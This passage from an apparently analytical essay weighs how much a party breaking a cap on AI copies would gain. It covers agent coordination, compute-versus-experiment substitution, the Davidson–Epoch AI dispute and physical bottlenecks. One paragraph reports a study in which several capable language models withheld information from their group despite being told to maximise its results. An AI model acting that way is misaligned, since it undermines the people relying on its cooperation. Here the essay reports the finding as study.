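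The agents had no orchestrator. Each one claimed a task by writing a small text file, and usually picked the next most obvious problem. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling the core of Linux was a single large task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part of the remainder. He could divide the work this way only because a working compiler already existed. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and the agents' finished compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with all its optimizations switched off.

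Carlini's agents started each session with no memory of earlier ones and spent much of their time orienting themselves. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 read for each one written. Agents also reread their own work, so coordination accounts for only part of this reading.

By July, Cursor had rebuilt its system. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) compared the old and new versions on building SQLite, a widely used database program, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Hyrax (2026) reports that with one model, Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents' changes to the code clash, in under two hours. The new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. A run cost between $1,339 and $10,565, depending on which models did the planning and the work.

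The largest well-documented team worked on mathematics. In September, dozens of Anthropic's agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November, Martin (2026) described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* how 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof with general-purpose tools and a shared database. Formal proofs suit large teams unusually well because once a program has checked an intermediate result, every other agent can use it without reading its proof or worrying that it will change.

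These projects show that hundreds of agents, and in mathematics a thousand, can work on one goal and keep making progress. They don't show how much faster a thousand agents are than a hundred, because nobody published a comparison with the same model, tools and task. The agents in all of these projects could also use tests or a proof checker to see whether they were making progress, but much AI research has neither.

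### Why copies might coordinate better than people

Much of what makes large companies slow doesn't apply to copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that software copies of human brains, if they shared values, could form "superorganisms" whose members would accept even their own deletion for the good of the group. Such a group would have little need to bargain over pay or guard against disloyalty.

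The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that with AI, a firm could copy its best worker along with everything that worker knows, and that copies of its chief executive could look into far more decisions than any person has time for.

Opinions differ on how much today's agents gain from working together. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, argues that what a colony of models can do together matters more than what each can do alone. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable.

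Copying nearly eliminates some costs. A company that hired nine million people would need years to recruit and train them, but the defector's extra copies start with the same skills as the first million. They also don't negotiate salaries or leave for a competitor.

Copying can also greatly reduce the work of bringing new team members up to date. Carlini's agents began each session with no context, but a firm can let one copy study a project and then duplicate it with its full context. A thousand copies would start with the same understanding of the project, which no human team can do. The firm still needs enough chip memory to hold that context for every copy.

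Managing the agents may also take less human time. In Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a software consultant recalls that he could sensibly supervise only two or three agents by hand. He now uses a hedge fund's tool that runs from two to more than a hundred copies of Claude, which can talk to each other. He discloses that the fund has a large stake in Anthropic.

### Costs that copying leaves in place

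Copies stop being identical as soon as they start on different tasks. If each of a million copies wrote a report of just 20 words a day, a copy would have to read 20 million words a day to follow everything. Whoever runs the copies therefore still needs summaries and managers, and each summary leaves something out. They could also train the model on what all the copies have learned, but that takes time and computing power, and new differences build up in the meantime.

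Copies might not share goals, either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models in groups. The models were told to maximize the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by doing so.

Some of this was easy to fix. Explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the results of models that had struggled with the task itself, and small rewards for sharing helped those that had held back. This suggests that a firm can get its copies to cooperate, but only if it designs for cooperation.

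Copies also compete for shared resources such as files and chips, and their similarity can make this worse. Carlini's sixteen agents all started at the same place on the Linux problem, whereas sixteen different engineers might have started at different places. Copies are less reliable at checking each other's work too, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Copying reduces the effort of starting a team and perhaps part of β in Gunther's formula, but it does little to reduce α. The defector can reduce α by reorganising the work, as Cursor did with planners and Carlini did with GCC.

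A compliant party with a million copies faces nearly all the same coordination problems as a defector with ten million. Coordination therefore reduces the defector's relative advantage by less than the difficulty of running ten million copies might suggest. If the work divides cleanly, one more layer of managers may be enough to keep most of the tenfold gain. On a single project whose parts all depend on each other, both parties may already have more copies than they can use.

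But the defector would be the first to run ten million copies, and would have to find out on its own what goes wrong at that scale. Cursor took about six months to get from its January system to the one it described in July. If the defector took as long to reorganise, it could lose much of its head start, especially in an open breach, where its rivals can start adding copies at once.

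## Chips shared between running copies and running experiments

Even if the defector reorganises quickly and its ten million copies work well together, they still have to find out which of their ideas are good, and in AI research that usually takes an experiment. The copies use chips to think up ideas, write code and interpret results, and the experiments use chips too. With a fixed stock of chips, running more copies therefore leaves fewer for testing their ideas.

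Little is public about how firms divide their chips between running copies and running experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. They found no data on how much firms spend on running copies for research. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start, so until recently running copies used very little of the research compute.

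### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu use it to split the research effort F in the research equation into experiment compute K and cognitive work L:

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments count. At σ = 1 this formula is undefined, and F = K^γ · L^(1−γ) replaces it.

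- **σ below 1:** the inputs are complements. With a fixed number of experiments, no amount of thinking can raise effort above a certain ceiling. At σ = 0, extra copies add nothing unless experiments grow in proportion.
- **σ = 1:** there is no ceiling, and each doubling of cognitive work raises effort by the same percentage.
- **σ above 1:** the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments.

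Doubling both inputs doubles F at every value of σ, so a defector with ten times the chips for copies and ten times the chips for experiments would get ten times the effort. σ matters when the defector has many more copies but few or no extra experiments.

### Ten times the copies, the same experiments

Suppose the defector runs ten times as many copies as a compliant party but has the same number of chips for experiments. Copies and chips each have a weight of 0.5, and the compliant party has 1 unit of each. At σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so the defector's effort is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times the compliant party's.

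| σ | Defector's effort | Most it could reach with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | no limit |

A defector with 10 times as many copies would thus have only 1.8 to 4.3 times as much research effort. The gain in speed is smaller still if λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, the defector would work 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

### A fixed stock of chips

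The defector may instead have to take its extra inference chips away from experiments. Suppose all parties own the same number of chips, and the cap lets a compliant party use only 10% of them for copies, so it uses the other 90% for experiments. If the defector splits its chips evenly between the two, it can run five times as many copies as a compliant party but has only 56% as much compute for experiments.

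| σ | Compliant party's effort | Defector's effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Now the defector gains most when σ is low, rather than when it is high as in the first example. The compliant party has plenty of chips for experiments but too few copies to make good use of them. If thinking and experiments are poor substitutes, those spare chips can't make up for the missing copies.

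Complementarity therefore limits what a defector gains from extra copies if it already had enough, but raises the gain from breaking a cap that has made copies the scarce input. If the cap let compliant parties use 40% of their chips for copies, a defector that split its chips evenly between copies and experiments would get only 4% more research effort at σ = 0.5. Such a cap would give the parties little reason to cheat, but would also barely slow their research.

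The defector can also use too many of its chips for copies. If it used all of them this way, it would have ten times as many copies as the compliant party but could run no experiments. Its effort would be zero for any σ up to 1. Even at σ = 2, its effort would be 0.25, less than the compliant party's 0.40.

The defector's edge also grows as software improves, because only the defector can run more copies. If each copy needed only a third as many chips, and the defector still split its chips evenly, its edge at σ = 0.5 would grow from 2.8 times to 4.1 times. If each experiment also needed only a third as many chips, the edge would grow to 7.8 times, because the compliant party would have even more experiments than its copies could use.

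### What AI firms' spending shows about σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI firms bought. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a firm that wants to do a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more compute per researcher. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should rise by σ percent:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

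Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. They fitted this line to 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. The result was σ = 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which would make the two inputs strong substitutes.

They also tried a version in which research needs experiments close in size to the firm's largest training runs, so the compute needed per experiment grows in proportion to training compute. For this version, they replaced research compute with research compute divided by training compute, which is roughly the number of near-frontier experiments the firm can run. They estimated σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

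Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms used more of it per employee, as they would if compute and staff were substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Firms kept paying for these experiments instead of shifting their spending towards staff, which suggests that compute and staff are complements.

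A defector's gain depends heavily on which of the two estimates is right. In the first example above, ten times the copies would multiply its effort by 4.6 if σ is 2.58, but wouldn't raise it at all if σ is zero. In the second, breaking the tight cap would multiply its effort by 1.2 if σ is 2.58 and by 5 if σ is zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assumed to be a third of training compute in every firm and year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs that year, though the two figures probably define training differently. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier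 experiments never changed, which makes it hard to learn how firms trade them off against other inputs. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

The other data are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, some of the wages come from job advertisements, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each firm was using. They also treat all labour as the same and assume that AI did no research before 2025, so even a perfect estimate would describe human researchers rather than AI copies.

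They ran several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. In the second version, σ always stayed near or below zero. In the first, σ fell to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they used only data from 2020 onwards, so the true value could easily be 1. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements.

If the first version were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, yet it changed the answer completely. This is some evidence against the first version, but it doesn't show that the second is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets, then measure how much each team gets done. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster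 they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### When σ rules out an explosion

The value of σ also affects whether the feedback loop between software and copies could cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. In this loop, cognitive work grows but experiment compute doesn't. Whitfill and Wu show that growth then becomes explosive only under these conditions:

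| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

For example, if φ = 0.6, λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, then φ + λ is 1.1, so an explosion happens if σ is above 1. At σ = 1, the corresponding sum is 0.85 and growth gradually slows. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually stops extra copies from helping. An explosion then requires φ above 1, in which case even a fixed number of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

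Under a binding cap, only the defector has this feedback loop, which could make its progress accelerate if σ is above 1.

### The dispute between Epoch AI and Tom Davidson

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used a simple model in which cognitive work alone drives progress, and warned that this would overstate the case for explosive growth if experiments matter a lot and better software doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need.

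Epoch AI researchers have since put numbers to this caveat, in an argument that Tom Davidson quotes and answers in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They say that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, but that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI's researchers argue that at that value, an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

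Davidson reconstructs this argument by asking how fast progress could get with unlimited cognitive work and no extra experiment compute. If cognitive work and compute have equal weights, effort can rise by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 6 for Epoch AI's figure. The economic estimates of σ that Davidson mentions run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which correspond to maximum speeds between 2 and 100 times today's.

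A defector's edge depends on how close the compliant parties already are to this ceiling. Suppose a firm used to have a thousand human researchers and now runs a million copies, each doing as much work as one person, so its cognitive work has already risen a thousandfold. The last column below shows what ten million copies would add, compared with the same tenfold increase from the balanced starting point in the first example.

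| σ | Ceiling on effort | Gain from ten times the copies, balanced start | Gain from ten times the copies, after a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | none | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

From a balanced start, it makes little difference which estimate of σ is right. But once copies are plentiful, the defector gains about 10% at Epoch AI's value and more than 200% at σ = 1, so small differences in σ matter a great deal under a generous cap.

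Davidson thinks σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He argues partly that the economic estimates are a poor guide, because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to rely on 0.7, but the true value could still be lower.

Davidson also points out that producers can substitute one input for another more easily once they have had time to reorganise. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of labour well at first, but later invent methods that suit it. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could invent such methods in days or weeks. Cursor spent six months working on its agent teams, which suggests a slower pace, at least for the agents of 2026.

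He also argues that economic estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Smarter workers matter in an intelligence explosion, in which the AI itself improves. A defector that just runs more copies of the model everyone else has doesn't get this benefit, though it could gain from speed if it used its chips to run faster copies.

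### Whether small experiments are enough

The most important disagreement, in my reading of the dispute, would be about experiments themselves.

Davidson argues that research depends on the number of experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each one needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a firm can train twice as many small models on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, F rises in proportion to software quality, and explosive growth requires only φ + λ > 1, even if σ is below 1.

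A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better software doesn't increase their number because a firm will use the same improvements to make its largest models more capable, and the experiments have to stay close to those models. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also notes that over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

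The historical evidence is mixed. In a guest post for Epoch AI, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and found that the largest algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But an idea that needs a lot of compute to show its full value can first be tested with much less. Google researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, on one machine with eight chips in 2017.

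Cunningham and colleagues discuss an estimate by Gundlach and others that algorithms for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only large models, copies that can run only small experiments may miss them. Even if the copies found them, the defector couldn't benefit until it had enough compute to train a large model. However, firms may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different methods.

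Davidson also argues against a low ceiling. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could design much better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. This is a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low. He adds that there are several routes to better AI, such as improving the tools around a model or having models produce training data, and that a shortage of compute would have to block all of them.

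His view is closer to Epoch AI's than these arguments might suggest. An earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assumed σ = 1, which he now considers probably a bit too high. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) in under a year without more hardware.

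### Measuring who chooses better experiments

There is now some experimental evidence on whether better thinking can save compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at choosing experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt became the baseline.

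Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill by how much compute it saves. If the expert reaches a given score after 40 chip-hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

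This supports Davidson's claim that skill can get more out of a fixed amount of experiment compute, but it doesn't directly favour a defector. If all parties run the same model, they all save the same compute. The savings do change which input is scarce. In the first example above, if better choices made everyone's experiment compute 2.3 times as productive, having ten times as many copies would multiply the defector's effort by 2.7 at σ = 0.5, up from 1.8. At σ = 2, the multiplier would fall from 4.3 to 3.5.

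A defector would gain more if it could use its extra inference compute to choose better experiments than its rivals. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something close to this by making an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer. In one version, it had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model searched the literature more widely, predicted results and listed criteria for stopping an experiment. It needed 1.38 times less compute than the same model at its normal maximum setting, but total cost was 53% higher. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Compliant parties could do the same, because a cap on copies doesn't limit how long each copy thinks.

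Thinking could replace an experiment if a model could predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

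### How far the results carry over

The tasks in TasteVal are small and easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Each run also used only one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. A large company running thousands of experiments in parallel might see a larger or smaller saving.

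Models also improved much faster at saving compute than at reaching better final results. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the tasks may give researchers little reason to invent anything.

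TasteVal gives each model its problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can pick a good one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. A defector could waste much of its compute if its copies choose experiments well but choose poor problems to work on.

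Choosing experiments well could still greatly affect the feedback loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI progress accelerates on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, raises research effort by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at around 9%, but leave out skill at choosing experiments, which TasteVal measures. Jaffe and Sherburn find that this skill has recently doubled every 4.6 points, which makes experiments about 15% more productive per point.

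With this added, the model implies self-sustaining acceleration for most plausible parameter values, provided AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, acceleration is self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, which assume that skill at choosing experiments grows as fast in research on large clusters as in tasks on a single chip.

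## Data, physical experiments and other inputs that copies cannot supply

AI experiments need little besides chips and electricity, and many take only hours or days. A defector may also want its copies to develop drugs, materials or better chips. That work depends on physical measurements, some of which take months no matter how many copies the defector runs.

Suppose a project takes two years, one spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast thinking would only halve that time. If a compliant party's copies already think ten times as fast as its human researchers did, the project takes 1.1 years. A defector that did the thinking ten times faster still would finish about a month earlier.

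### Weak links

Economists call the slow part of such a project a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe production as a set of tasks that are all essential:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, which amounts to adding up the time each task takes, as in the two-year project. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely fast, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

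Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of their work, growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may prevent that.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much weak links mattered in the past. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, they find, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did at the tasks they already performed. A defector that puts nine million more copies on work that copies already do would be similarly limited. It would gain more if its copies took over a task that people still do, such as preparing laboratory samples, but compliant parties that run the same model could probably hand over that task too.

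Forecasts differ on how soon the weak links will disappear. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues historical patterns. If AI makes the whole economy grow like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come earlier, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. These forecasts all cover decades, but a defector's head start may last months.

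### Data and feedback from the world

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock of this text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Its median estimate for OpenAI's hardware in October 2025 was 19 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, one firm's copies could write 300 trillion tokens in 16 days, but most of that text would repeat or rearrange what the model had already learned.

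Synthetic data, meaning training data that AI produces, is far more useful when something outside the model can check it. Copies can attempt a million programming problems, run the tests and keep the solutions that pass. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 purely by playing against itself, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Copies cannot check the safety of a new drug this way, because no comparable rule determines whether it is safe.

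In some fields the missing data can only come from new equipment. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the example of particle physicists, who have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The Large Hadron Collider took about ten years to build.

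Extra copies can collect some data themselves. If the defector uses its nine million extra copies to serve customers, it can learn from up to ten times as many jobs as a compliant party, including the ones that went wrong. This could improve its next model even though its excess factor in research is still 1. But if a copy gives advice on a five-year investment, nobody will know for five years whether the advice was good.

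Data may also matter less than this suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data, in which case a data shortage need not stop AI from improving. In the economic model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital shifts towards tasks with little data when tasks complement one another, which helps automation spread. Compliant parties would also benefit from both effects.

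### Cells, animals and people

Amodei estimates that in biology, growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years.

Companies developed the COVID vaccines unusually fast. In January 2020, Moderna finalised its vaccine's design two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. AI copies that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months.

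Copies could have saved more time by planning the trials, finding volunteers and preparing the paperwork. Amodei counts nine months to approval for vaccines of this type and thinks about two months would have been enough. But each volunteer needed two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus to compare the groups. Recruiting twice as many volunteers would have roughly halved that last wait, but it takes people and doses, which copies don't supply.

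Trials of drugs that barely work have to be larger and longer, because a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. If AI copies invented much better drugs, the trials could be shorter. To test drugs against ageing, researchers would need a reliable early sign that a drug works, or they might have to wait decades for results.

### Chip factories, power and machinery

A defector that wants many more chips than it already owns would need a manufacturer to make them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020, when it planned to spend about $12 billion on the project. It began construction in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, at more than $150 million each. Once a plant is running, a wafer of advanced chips typically takes around three months to process.

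More AI copies could speed up the design of a chip plant, the permit applications and the long search for why some chips come out faulty. They couldn't install the machines or skip the hundreds of steps each wafer goes through. Robots might do more of the physical work, but they would have to be built first.

Data centres can be built much faster than chip plants, in as little as four months by Finke's figure, but they need power. In the mid-2020s, American buyers of large power transformers often waited two years or more. Copies could look for sites with spare capacity or schedule computing for hours when the grid has surplus power, but they can't build transformers. Compliant parties order from the same few suppliers, so the defector has no obvious way to get transformers sooner unless it pays more or controls a supplier.

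### The marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists ask about the returns to labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a field that lacks data or has to wait for slow experiments may likewise gain little from more thinking. He adds three other limits: some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and customs restrict what people may do, and physics sets absolute bounds.

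He nevertheless expects a great deal from intelligence. A few discoveries, mostly of new tools for measuring or changing living things, drive much of the progress in biology, and he thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. His main evidence is that people could have made many of them earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries also don't depend on each other, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.

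Amodei therefore predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to a thousand years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year. These views are consistent if experiments impose a minimum delay but allow a huge amount of work in parallel. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, one reader doubts anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks.

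Amodei's tenfold speedup is for a world with millions of AI copies, compared with a world that has none. It doesn't measure what a defector would gain by going from one million copies to ten million, which could be much less.

### Planning around a wait

Better planning can remove many of the waits in a project. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, each test takes a week, and a test can use any mixture of compounds. Testing the compounds one at a time could take almost 20 years. Testing a mixture of half of them shows which half contains the active compound, and repeatedly halving that group in the same way identifies it in ten weeks.

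A cleverer plan takes one week. Researchers give the compounds ten-digit binary numbers, from 0 to 1,023, and test ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the right compound's number.

Real tests are noisier, and compounds in a mixture can interfere with each other. Still, one good idea can cut ten weeks of testing to one. That week is still needed, and a compliant party's million copies would surely have the same idea. The best second experiment also often depends on the first result in ways nobody can plan for. A defector can run many such projects in parallel only if it has enough laboratories.

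Simulation can sometimes replace physical experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take months or years of laboratory work to determine. But it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Simulation also does badly with chaotic systems. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements that are ten times as precise extend the forecast by less than a week.

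### What automated laboratories have done

Automated laboratories are a more direct way to try to shorten the wait for experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that the software chooses an experiment, turns it into instructions for the equipment, analyses the results and uses them to choose the next one.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to make a standard test protein more cheaply, using a mixture of chemicals and cell contents instead of living cells. In each round, GPT-5 designed thousands of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and almost 30,000 mixtures, the best one produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the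 previous record of $698.

The project took six months. The mixtures were supposed to react for 20 hours, so the six rounds would have needed only five days of reaction time if all the samples in a round had reacted at the same time. Nearly all of the six months therefore went to other things, such as running the many plates through a shared laboratory and improving the procedure between rounds. Better organisation and more robots could probably shorten much of that.

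More copies of GPT-5 would have helped much less, because the team already had plenty of ideas. GPT-5 suggested so many new ingredients that the team had it rank them, and the team couldn't buy most of the enzymes it wanted. People also changed the liquids that the robots handled poorly, and improved the DNA and cell extract halfway through.

These changes make it hard to tell how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. It beat the record only after people gave it internet access, tools for data analysis and the paper that described the previous record. With these, it needed three rounds and two months to do so, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), which also cautions that the result covers one protein in one system.

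The evidence from other laboratories is mixed. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) reports that AutoDNA, a laboratory for work on DNA and RNA, developed procedures as good as the best from human scientists. A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials, gives reason for caution about such claims, because in January 2026 its team corrected what it had reported about the novelty of its materials and the success of its syntheses (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). Running experiments faster may not produce more knowledge if the results are misread.

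In biology, AI copies are most useful when the data already exist. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that thousands of agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents found possible biological mechanisms, which scientists now have to test.

### Mathematics, where nothing has to be built

In mathematics, copies can do all the work. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. They proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into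 Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem. If they used as many tokens per day of human work as GPT-5 did on METR's software tasks, they did very roughly 65 to 650 years of human work in under four days. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars, far less than a chip plant costs.

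The next month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a statement from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day. People had proved the conjecture only in two dimensions, but the new proof covers all dimensions.

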